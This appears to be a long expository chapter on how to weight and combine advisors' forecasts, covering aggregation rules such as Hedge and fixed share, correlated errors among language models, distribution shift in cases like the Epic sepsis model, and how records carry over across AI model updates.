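For single best guesses, the method of combining the experts' answers mattered more than the weights. Cooke and colleagues averaged the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and took the median of the result. This gave predictions 1.46 times closer to the truth than averaging the experts' medians did. Using Cooke's weights as well raised that to 1.65 times, a further improvement of only 13%.

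### How much worse is the crowd without this advisor?

Cooke's scores judge each expert separately, so two experts who make identical mistakes can both get high weights. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, judge each person by the difference they make to the group. For yes-or-no events, their score for the group's average forecast is *S* = 100 × (1 − squared error). Person *j*'s contribution is

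*C*ⱼ = average of (*S* with *j* − *S* without *j*),

taken over the events that *j* forecast. People with a negative contribution get no weight, and the others get weights proportional to their contributions.

A contribution measures what an advisor adds to the rest of the group. Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 30%, 30% and 60%, and it happens. The group's average is 40%, which scores 64. Without the third person, the average would be 30%, which scores 51, so the third person contributed 13 points. Removing either of the others would have raised the score to about 70, so each contributed about −6. If all three had said 90%, each would have contributed nothing, despite being nearly right.

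Budescu and Chen tested this on a public website where 1,233 volunteers forecast current events, and on professional forecasts collected by the European Central Bank. Contribution weights did better than both equal weights and weights based on each person's own past score, probably because the volunteers' forecasts were highly correlated. Nearly everyone does well on easy events, so individual scores don't separate people much, whereas contributions identify the people who were right when most of the group was wrong. Someone who disagrees with the group a few times and gets lucky will also look good on this measure, so Budescu and Chen required at least ten forecasts.

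### Exponential weights

Hedge, a rule from computer science, comes with a guarantee that holds however the outcomes arise. Each advisor starts with the same weight. After every question, the user multiplies each weight by *e*^(−*η* × loss), where the loss is the advisor's error on that question and *η* is a learning rate that the user chooses. If advisor *i* has a total loss of *L*ᵢ so far, its weight is

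*w*ᵢ = *e*^(−*ηL*ᵢ) / Σ *e*^(−*ηL*ⱼ).

If three advisors have Brier scores of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15 over 100 questions, their total losses are 10, 12 and 15. With *η* = 0.5, the terms are in the ratio 1 : *e*^(−1) : *e*^(−2.5), or 1 : 0.368 : 0.082. Dividing each term by their sum gives weights of about 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. If the advisors now forecast 80%, 60% and 30%, the combined forecast is 72%, compared with 57% under equal weights.

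The guarantee limits the regret, which is the combined forecast's total loss minus the best advisor's. The proof follows the sum of the weights before the user rescales them to add up to 1. That sum starts at *n*, the number of advisors, and is always at least the best advisor's own weight, *e*^(−*ηL*best). For squared error and *η* of at most 0.5, the function *e*^(−*η* × loss) curves downwards as the forecast varies. The weighted average forecast therefore gets at least as high a value of this function as the advisors do on average. It follows that the sum after the last question is at most *n* × *e*^(−*ηL*), where *L* is the combined forecast's total loss. Putting the two limits together gives

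*L* ≤ *L*best + ln(*n*)/*η*.

With three advisors and *η* = 0.5, the regret is at most 2.2, whether there are 100 questions or 10,000. For other losses between 0 and 1, such as counting wrong answers, the limit grows with the number of questions, *T*. A user who picks an advisor at random for each question, using the weights as probabilities, has an expected regret of at most ln(*n*)/*η* + *ηT*/8. The best choice of *η* reduces this limit to √(*T* ln(*n*)/2), or 7.4 for three advisors and 100 questions.

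The bound holds for any questions, even if they are correlated or chosen by an opponent. But it helps little on a short record. In the example, it limits the total loss to 12.2, while the limit with equal weights is 12.3, the average of the three advisors' losses. After 1,000 questions at the same rates, the limits would be 102 and 123, which is a useful difference.

By then Hedge would also have put practically all the weight on the best advisor. That is a drawback if the other two have different information, because the rule looks only at total losses and ignores whether the advisors' errors cancel. (Some versions let old losses fade, which helps when advisors' skills change.)

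### When the right answer lies outside the range

With positive weights that add up to 1, the combined forecast can't be higher than the highest forecast or lower than the lowest. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example where it should be higher. Someone picks a coin at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed one. Two advisors each see one flip of the chosen coin, both see heads, and both correctly put the chance of the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the combined answer is 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 4/5. Nobody can tell which answer is right from the forecasts alone, because they are identical in both cases.

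Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that a weighted average of differing, well-calibrated forecasts is always underconfident. Moving the average away from the base rate corrects this. For example, where it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast of 30% should go up, even though that brings it closer to 50%.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* when they tested whether two weaker language models could match a stronger one. They took forecasts from ForecastBench and sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with over 1,000 shared questions. In each group, they used half of the questions to fit a non-negative coefficient for each model in a pair, and the other half to test the pair. The coefficients did not have to add up to 1. The table compares the 1,121 fitted pairs with a plain average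 of each pair's forecasts.

| | Fitted coefficients | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that matched or beat the group's strongest model | 28.1% | 6.2% |
| Pairs within 5% of its Brier score | 65.1% | 30.8% |
| Pairs at least as good as both of their members | 95.7% | 65.7% |
| Groups with at least one pair that matched or beat the strongest model | 11 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

This is consistent with the combination puzzle, because Peng and colleagues had at least 500 training questions to estimate two coefficients, so estimation error was small. Larger teams hardly helped. The number of groups with a winning team was 11 with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

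The figure of 11 groups is the least reliable in the table, because Peng and colleagues identified the winning pairs by their test scores. A user would have to choose among about 70 pairs per group in advance, and could easily pick the wrong one. The random split also makes the fitted coefficients look better than they are, because it mixes earlier and later questions and can put closely related questions on both sides, such as whether it will rain in two cities or in only one of them. A user who fits weights on last year's questions and applies them to this year's should expect worse results.

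### Judging the reasoning when the record is short

A new advisor has no past accuracy on which to base a weight. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether written reasoning could be used instead. They used more than 55,000 forecasts with explanations that people had submitted to a US government-funded geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. A language model, GPT-4o, marked each explanation for 60 patterns, such as the use of statistics, extreme confidence or oversimplification. The researchers combined the marks into one score, using a formula fitted on one season, and checked how well the score predicted accuracy in the next.

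| Correlation with accuracy in the next season | Past accuracy | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Of a forecaster over the whole season | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Of a single forecast | 0.13 | 0.16 |

A forecaster's record was thus better than their reasoning at predicting their accuracy over a season, while the reasoning was slightly better at predicting the accuracy of a single forecast. The season figures also reflect how many questions people answered, so part of the 0.70 comes from steady participation rather than skill. Both correlations are low for single forecasts because an event correctly given a 10% chance still happens one time in ten, and the forecast then looks bad.

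Karvetski and colleagues then took the first 30 forecasts on each question and kept only the best 10 or 20. The clearest gains came from ranking the forecasters by past accuracy or by the average quality of their reasoning. Ranking the individual explanations helped little, even though their scores had the highest correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts. Those scores were useful for identifying bad forecasts but not for distinguishing good ones from excellent ones. The median of all 30 forecasts was harder to improve on than the mean, since a few extreme forecasts barely change a median.

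GPT-4o predicted accuracy from explanations better than people did. Other forecasters had rated a set of explanations for usefulness, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the automated score. The raters favoured long explanations, but length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

People wrote all of these explanations. AI systems produce fluent text easily, so a good reasoning score is probably weaker evidence about an AI advisor than about a person, though a bad score may still be a useful warning.

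A user can also weight advisors before any question has resolved, by comparing their answers with one another. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, scored forecasters against their peers and averaged only the forecasts of the top tenth (or the top ten people, whichever was more). On 14 sets of human forecasts, this was more accurate overall than four standard methods that also work without outcomes. This approach is riskier with language models, which often agree because they share a mistake.

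### Shared mistakes among language models

When two models both get a four-option question wrong, random guessing would lead them to the same wrong option a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially more agreement than that. Two Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so the errors of better models may be less varied.

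When models share mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got an exam question on Colombian law wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

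If *n* equally good advisors have errors with correlation *ρ*, averaging their estimates multiplies the error variance of a single advisor by (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. This factor approaches *ρ* as *n* grows, so at a correlation of 0.8, averaging a thousand advisors removes only about a fifth of the variance. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, cite an estimate that nine leading models used as judges provide about as much information as two independent votes. By this formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.44, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise the total to two and a half votes.

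A common suggestion is to choose models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested it with pairs of models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed the share of false claims that both models accepted, which went from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgments, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These figures come from classifiers that read the models' internal activity, not from their written answers. The formula shows why the effect is small. If both models accept 10% of false claims, that drop in correlation reduces shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Lowering both error rates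 from 10% to 8% while the correlation stays at 0.36 would reduce shared errors by as much.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors before anyone knows the right answers. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses every case in which both models accept only the false claim, so it gives only a minimum estimate of shared errors.

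## What is a record worth when the questions or the world change?

Weighting an advisor's answers by its past errors works only to the extent that future questions resemble past ones. An advisor with unchanged model weights and settings can still become less reliable because its users start asking about different things or because the facts behind the answers change. Statisticians say a distribution shift has occurred when the cases users now face differ from those that produced the record. How useful the record remains depends on what has shifted.

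### Different cases, base rates and rules

Suppose an advisor gets 95% of routine questions right and 60% of novel ones. Its overall accuracy depends on how often each type comes up:

accuracy = share of routine questions × 95% + share of novel questions × 60%.

The advisor scores 88% when 80% of its questions are routine. If its users then start answering the easy questions themselves, so that only 30% of the questions it gets are routine, its score falls to 70.5%. The drop comes entirely from the change in the mix of questions, since the advisor is as good as before at both routine and harder ones.

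A user who noted the type of each question can correct for this by putting the new shares into the formula, but the estimate becomes less precise. With 50 marked answers, 40 routine and 10 novel, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for the old mix and 11 for the new one, because the ten novel answers get 70% of the weight in the new estimate. If the record contains no novel questions, the user can't make this correction.

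A different mix of questions can also reverse a ranking. An advisor that gets 90% of routine questions and 50% of novel ones right is worse at both kinds than the better advisor. But if 80% of its questions are routine, it scores 82%, while the better advisor scores 70.5% on mostly novel ones. ForecastBench's comparison of AI systems with superforecasters therefore depends heavily on its adjustment for difficulty, because the two groups answered different questions.

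Base rates can change too. Suppose an AI tool flags 90% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients are ill, a flagged patient has a 69% chance of being ill. In a screening programme where 2% are ill, the chance is 16%. The tool is right 90% of the time in both places, so its overall accuracy gives no hint of the difference. If ill patients look the same in both places, and healthy ones do too, Bayes' rule supplies the correction:

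new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

Here the old odds are 2.25 to 1, and the correction multiplies them by (2/98)/(20/80), or 0.082. That gives odds of 0.18 to 1, which is the 16% probability.

Neither correction works when the relation between evidence and outcome changes. Suppose a legal advisor has been right 95% of the time about whether a certain kind of clause is enforceable, and a new statute then makes such clauses void. The advisor's record measures how well it knew the old law, and reweighting that record can't show how well it knows the new one. This change is also harder to spot than a change in the mix of questions. A user can see a new mix before any outcomes arrive, but questions about the clause look the same as before.

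### The Epic sepsis model

Real cases usually combine several of these changes. Epic, which sells electronic health records to US hospitals, developed a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic itself reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, also chosen at random, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

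In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At a commonly used threshold, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis.

The AUC compares ill patients with healthy ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each, so different base rates can't explain why it was lower. One likely cause is that the two tests defined sepsis differently. Another is that the model counted doctors' orders for antibiotics as evidence. These orders mostly show that a doctor already suspects an infection, and how strongly they point to sepsis depends on a hospital's habits. In a later Michigan study (Kamran et al., 2024), much of the model's apparent skill came from a period when the warning was no longer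 needed. The AUC was 0.87 when the study counted scores from the whole stay and 0.62 when it counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

Then, in the spring of 2020, the pandemic changed the mix of patients as hospitals cancelled elective surgery and filled with people who had COVID-19. Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Michigan switched its alerts off that April. In 2022 Epic released a reworked model that used a more standard definition of sepsis and relied less on antibiotic orders. Epic advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

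### Storms stronger than any in the training data

With the sepsis model, nobody can fully separate the causes. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a cleaner test in their 2025 paper, *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained several copies of an AI weather model, FourCastNet, on weather from 1979 to 2015. One copy was trained on all the data, and another on the data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. They then had the copies forecast Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

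The copies were about equally accurate on global weather, so a user comparing their general records would have had no reason to prefer one. But the copy trained without strong storms could not extrapolate from weaker ones, and it badly underestimated the Category 5 storms. Copies trained without strong storms from only one ocean basin still showed some skill there, so the model could apply what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

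The experiment tested one model, and weather services use AI models whose training data include strong storms and which have done well on real hurricanes. The experiment matters for track records because extreme cases are so rare that they barely affect an average score, even though they may be the main reason someone wants a forecast.

### Do frozen models get worse?

A language model's training data ends on some date, and the world keeps changing after it. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured the effect on forecasting with Daily Oracle, a set of questions that language models write from each day's news. They tested a range of models on 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024. Between the start and the end of that period, performance fell by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33%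 on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models recent news articles improved their answers but did not stop the decline.

Many of the earlier events happened before the models' training data ended, so a model could have read about the outcomes, and part of this fall is probably not a loss of forecasting skill. But this doesn't explain why the decline continued after the training data ended.

Newer models may also decline. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal question answering, reports that in earlier experiments with the FreshBench benchmark, newer models were more capable but often declined faster on questions about the future. Dai and colleagues are sceptical of FreshBench because it has only 2,769 questions, drawn unevenly from a forecasting website over 20 months.

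The decline isn't universal. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, sorted test questions by the date of the underlying material. As that material became more recent, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got worse at predicting which papers a scientific article cites but better at answering questions about news. The models didn't change, but their scores depended on the dates of the material they were tested on.

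Thomas and colleagues then tested how best to predict a model's next score from its earlier ones, using 19 open models and 12 datasets from fields such as medicine, law and patents. The usual method is to average the results on all the old questions. Using only the latest year's score instead reduced the average prediction error by about a third, and using only the latest month's score reduced it by about a fifth. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the reduction was 45%.

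Recent scores helped less with choosing between models. The latest month's score predicted the next month's best model no better than the pooled average did, because much of the monthly change affected all the models alike. So when a whole field gets harder, a user may need to trust every advisor less without changing which one they consult. With yearly scores, though, methods that took account of dates roughly halved the number of choices that were more than two percentage points worse than the best available model.

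### Giving old answers less weight

Using only the latest month throws away a lot of evidence. Discounting keeps more of it by multiplying the weight of every old answer by a constant factor each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.98, the newest answer has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.98, and the one 50 places back 0.36. The weights can never add up to more than 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50, so Laplace's rule treats even a very long record as about 50 answers. But luck affects the discounted average only about as much as it would a plain average of 99 answers, because many older answers still contribute a little. Thomas and colleagues found that one form of discounting, exponential smoothing, predicted monthly scores better than the latest month alone.

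The factor has to balance two kinds of error. A low factor leaves few answers, so luck has a large effect. A high factor keeps answers from when the advisor was better or worse than it is now. The table shows both errors, in percentage points, for an advisor that is right about 85% of the time and is losing one percentage point of accuracy every 50 questions. The last column combines them as the square root of the sum of their squares.

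| Discount factor | Typical error from luck | Error from old answers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| 0.98 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.995 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The best factor here is about 0.99. It would be 1 if the advisor's accuracy were stable, and it should be lower the faster the accuracy changes. Users rarely know the rate of change beforehand, but they can try several factors on the existing record and see which would have predicted it best.

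No factor reduces the error caused by outcomes that arrive late. If a user asks 50 questions a month and each takes six months to resolve, the newest marked answer is 300 questions old. At the rate of decline in the table, that adds six percentage points to the error in every row. The user could mark questions that resolve faster, but then the record would cover a different mix of questions.

Discounting suits gradual change. After an abrupt one, such as a new law, it is better to drop everything from before the change, provided the user can tell that there was one. Suppose an advisor gets 45 of its first 50 answers right and then 12 of the next 20. Under the uniform prior behind Laplace's rule, the probability of a particular sequence with *r* right answers out of *n* is

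*r*!(*n* − *r*)! / (*n* + 1)!

If the advisor's accuracy stayed the same throughout, we apply this calculation once, to 57 right out of 70. If it changed after question 50, we apply the calculation to each part and multiply the results. The second result is about 12 times the first. So if a statute took effect after question 50, and the user had thought it as likely as not to affect the advisor's accuracy, the probability that it did is now 92%. Laplace's rule puts the advisor's current accuracy at 59% using only the last 20 answers and 81% using all 70. Weighting these estimates by 92% and 8% gives about 61%.

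Without a prior reason to suspect a change at question 50, the case for one is much weaker. If the user assumes a 1% chance of a change between any two consecutive answers, the odds of a change at exactly that point are only about 0.12 to 1, although possible changes at nearby points raise the odds that one happened around then.

Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, use a similar calculation to combine forecasts that many people make on one question over several months. The calculation starts with a constant chance of a change between one forecast and the next, which by itself would discount older forecasts. It then adjusts the chance of a change at each point according to whether the forecasts before and after it look different. Each forecast's weight is the probability that it came after the latest change. On a 2017 question about whether Donald Trump would still be president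 in 2019, forecasts from after early August got weights of 0.8 or more, and earlier ones got less than 0.25. Hassoun and colleagues report that the method beat standard ones across 650 Metaculus questions. It detects changes in what forecasters think, which are visible at once, but changes in their accuracy become visible only when questions resolve.

Rules for weighting several advisors also need a way to discount old results. Hedge, the exponential-weights rule, reacts very slowly when the better advisor changes. Suppose one advisor has an average squared error of 0.10 and another 0.20, and their error rates swap after 500 questions. With a learning rate *η* of 0.5, the second advisor's weight has fallen to about one part in 70 billion by the time of the swap, and it takes another 500 questions to equal the first advisor's.

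In 1998 Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth proposed a remedy called the fixed-share rule. After each Hedge update, the rule takes a small fraction *α* of each advisor's weight and divides it equally among the others. If *α* is 0.5%, the second advisor's weight never drops below about 9% in this example, and it overtakes the first about 35 questions after the swap. The drawback is that the worse advisor keeps that 9% even when nothing is changing.

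Fixed share has a guarantee like Hedge's, but against a tougher standard, which is a user who always knows the best advisor and switches *k* times in *T* questions. For squared error and *η* = 0.5, the combined forecast's total loss exceeds that user's by at most

[ln(*n*) + *k* ln((*n* − 1)/*α*) + (*T* − *k* − 1) ln(1/(1 − *α*))] / *η*.

With three advisors, 1,000 questions, two switches and *α* = 0.2%, this limit is about 34, compared with 2.2 for Hedge against the best single advisor. Nearly all the difference comes from not knowing when the switches happen or which advisor takes over.

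Some advisors give ranges, such as a delivery time of 10 to 14 days, and a user may want the ranges to contain the truth 90% of the time. Conformal prediction sets the width of the next range from past errors. In the simplest version, the range extends on each side of the best guess by an amount that 90% of past errors stayed below. That fails if errors grow. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced an adaptive version, which changes the target after every outcome:

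new miss rate = old miss rate + *γ* × (10% − 1 if the truth fell outside the range, or 10% − 0 if it fell inside).

With *γ* = 0.05, one miss lowers the rate from 10% to 5.5%, so the next range has to cover 94.5% of past errors. Each success raises the rate by half a percentage point, so nine successes undo one miss. Over 1,000 questions, the share of misses will be within 1.9 percentage points of 10%, however the world changes. This guarantee covers only the average, so the next range may be much more or less reliable than 90%. After a long run of misses, the ranges can also become too wide to be useful.

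### From plain forecasts to conditional ones

All of these methods need some marked answers of the new kind. An advisor with a good record on ordinary forecasts may have no record on conditional ones, such as how likely a recession is if the central bank raises rates. Conditional forecasts matter more to someone making a decision, but many can never be marked because the condition doesn't come true.

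Alexander reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and would not guess whether it was ahead of the average smart person.

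Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used simulated worlds in *ForecastBench-Sim* to avoid the problem of unresolved conditions. They paused eight games of FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations compete, and continued each one 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of continuations in which an event happened gave its true probability. A language model read a report on the paused game and forecast an event, then forecast it again after learning one fact about what happened later.

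When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five percentage points, the models changed their estimates in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. After they were given the fact, their estimates had an average squared distance of 0.119 from the true probability. Ignoring the fact and using the event's frequency in other games gave a smaller average squared distance, 0.064, and none of the 24 models did better than that.

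That result may reflect the game more than the conditions. On ordinary FreeCiv questions with middling probabilities, none of the models beat a forecast based on how often the event happened in other games either. The models were also mostly on their lowest reasoning settings, and they saw only a written report, while the simulation continued from the full state of the game. In a disease simulation where the condition was a vaccination campaign, every model that Lee and colleagues scored beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine.

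The models' ranking carried over better than their accuracy. Their ranking across the simulated worlds correlated at 0.90 with their ranking on Metaculus's leaderboard of AI forecasters, but at only 0.37 with their ranking on ForecastBench's. A record on ordinary questions can therefore help somewhat in choosing which model to ask a new kind of question, even when it is little help in judging how far to trust the answer.

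Lee and colleagues also looked at forecasts of disasters and other rare events in a city-building simulation. The events' true probabilities were 5% or less and averaged 1.5%. Every model overestimated them, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%. A record made up of questions with more even odds would not have revealed this error.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters with excellent records on other subjects have done badly at predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one of the six that remained, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium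 Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours.

A 5% forecast for an event that then happens has a squared error of 0.90, close to the worst possible. But among 20 independent events that each have a true probability of 5%, there is a 64% chance that at least one happens. Whether a surprise counts against a forecaster depends on how many similar forecasts turned out as expected.

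Suppose a forecaster is either calibrated or gives a 5% chance to events that happen 25% of the time. If one out of 20 events given a 5% chance happens, the evidence favours the forecaster being calibrated by about 18 to 1. If three out of four happen, it favours the forecaster being miscalibrated by about 99 to 1. Someone who hears only that a "5%" event happened can't tell which of these records it came from.

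In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) lists other misses in forecasts of AI progress, found by comparing forecasts from the previous 18 months or so with what happened.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
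| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054.

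A run of misses in the same direction is much stronger evidence of a flaw than one missed 5% forecast, but these misses are not independent. If AI progresses faster than expected, it will beat most forecasts about test scores, task lengths and revenue together. Many of the misses on the list may therefore come from a single mistake about the pace of progress. Todd blames his own early misses largely on such a mistake. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected this.

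Other forecasts about AI held up. Todd notes that he and most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Three of his five formal forecasts were within his stated ranges. So a user has reason to raise forecasts of AI's abilities, but less reason to raise forecasts of its economic effects.

The right adjustment also depends on the forecaster. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, predicted very fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their project's own numbers in February 2026 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July their estimate was about 75%. Adjusting every AI forecast upwards would have made this one less accurate.

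## How much of an old version's record carries over to a new one?

A new version of an AI model usually gets more answers right than the one it replaces, but it can miss some that the old one got right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients.

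Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients, 400 of them elderly. She still checks the AI's predictions for younger patients and catches every error there, but she no longer checks its predictions for elderly patients. If the old version made 50 errors, all on younger patients, she acted on none of them. If the new version makes only 20 errors, but all on elderly patients, she acts on all 20.

### The compatibility score

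Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of change with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

In the example, the score is 930/950, or 0.979, which is no better than the 0.98 that an unrelated model with 98% accuracy would get if its errors fell at random. The doctor would learn more from the score on elderly patients alone, which is 380/400, or 0.95, because those are the cases she has stopped checking.

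Bansal and colleagues studied how people cope with AI updates by paying online workers to play a game with an AI assistant called Marvin. In each of 150 rounds, Marvin labelled an object as defective or not. Players who accepted the label gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was 80% accurate at first, so accepting every label also earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Players could make money only by learning which objects Marvin tended to mislabel, such as blue squares.

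At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group of players, it kept making errors on the same kind of object. For another, it made errors on only some of the objects it used to get wrong, such as small blue squares. For the last group, it began to make errors on objects it had previously got right. Those players did worse than they would have with the old version, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors. Compatible updates, which added no new kinds of error, improved players' results.

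A player who knew the old pattern perfectly would earn 3.2 cents a round. If an update moved all of Marvin's errors to objects for which this player accepted Marvin's labels, earnings would fall to 0.2 cents (0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) until the player noticed. The game may exaggerate the problem for experts such as doctors, who will sometimes see that a prediction makes no sense. Players could not spot a wrong label because the correct labels were random.

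Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates by training one classifier on 200 examples and its successor on 5,000. They tested two types of classifier on predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. The successor was better at ranking cases by risk every time, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score is better evidence about the old classifier than about updates in general. If the successor was at least as accurate overall, a score of 0.40 means the old classifier was right at most 62.5% of the time.

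Developers can train for compatibility. Training normally minimises a loss, and Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × ordinary loss on the cases that the old version got right.

With *λ* = 1, these cases count double. In the simulations, moderate values of *λ* raised compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but reaching the highest compatibility scores reduced accuracy much more. Training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, partly because the new version also copies the old one's mistakes. Other researchers have since developed related methods for image classifiers, such as the one in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). Users can't apply any of these methods, so they have to find out what an update has broken.

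### New errors in language-model updates

Recent studies have measured such losses in language models. Sheng and Lu (2026) studied updates of small open models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey.

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old versions in the study had between 43 and 125 correct solutions, and each update lost between 10 and 17 of them. Every update therefore lost at least 8% of the old version's correct solutions, and the compatibility scores, which measure the share kept, must lie between 0.60 and 0.92. On MBPP, another programming test, the same calculation gives a range of 0.67 to 0.94.

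Sheng and Lu found that the old version's uncertainty explains only some of the correct answers lost in an update, and fewer of them on harder tasks. The new version's confidence was the best predictor of these losses on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. Comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No signal was best for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest questions back to the old version, but users can do that only until the company retires it.

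Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) also tested commercial models in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. The models graded each passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted how often the grade exactly matched a human's. They kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model. The table lists the versions in order of release and gives their results for the simpler of two sets of instructions on questions from 2019.

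| Model family | Versions | Exact matches with human grades |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 2.5, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 | 42.7%, 47.6%, 48.3%, 45.0%, 46.7% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 2.5, 3.1, 3.5 | 45.1%, 46.8%, 54.1% |
| GPT Mini | 4o, 4.1, 5, 5.4 | 55.8%, 45.8%, 35.6%, 35.1% |

Exact matches with the human grades fell by 20 percentage points between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, so GPT-5 Mini misgraded at least 36% of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly. The correlation with the human grades, however, fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. GPT-5 Mini ranked the passages nearly as well but used the four grades differently. The old record is therefore a much better guide to how well the new model ranks passages than to how often it gives the exact grade. With more detailed instructions, the same change of model raised exact matches from 39% to 45%.

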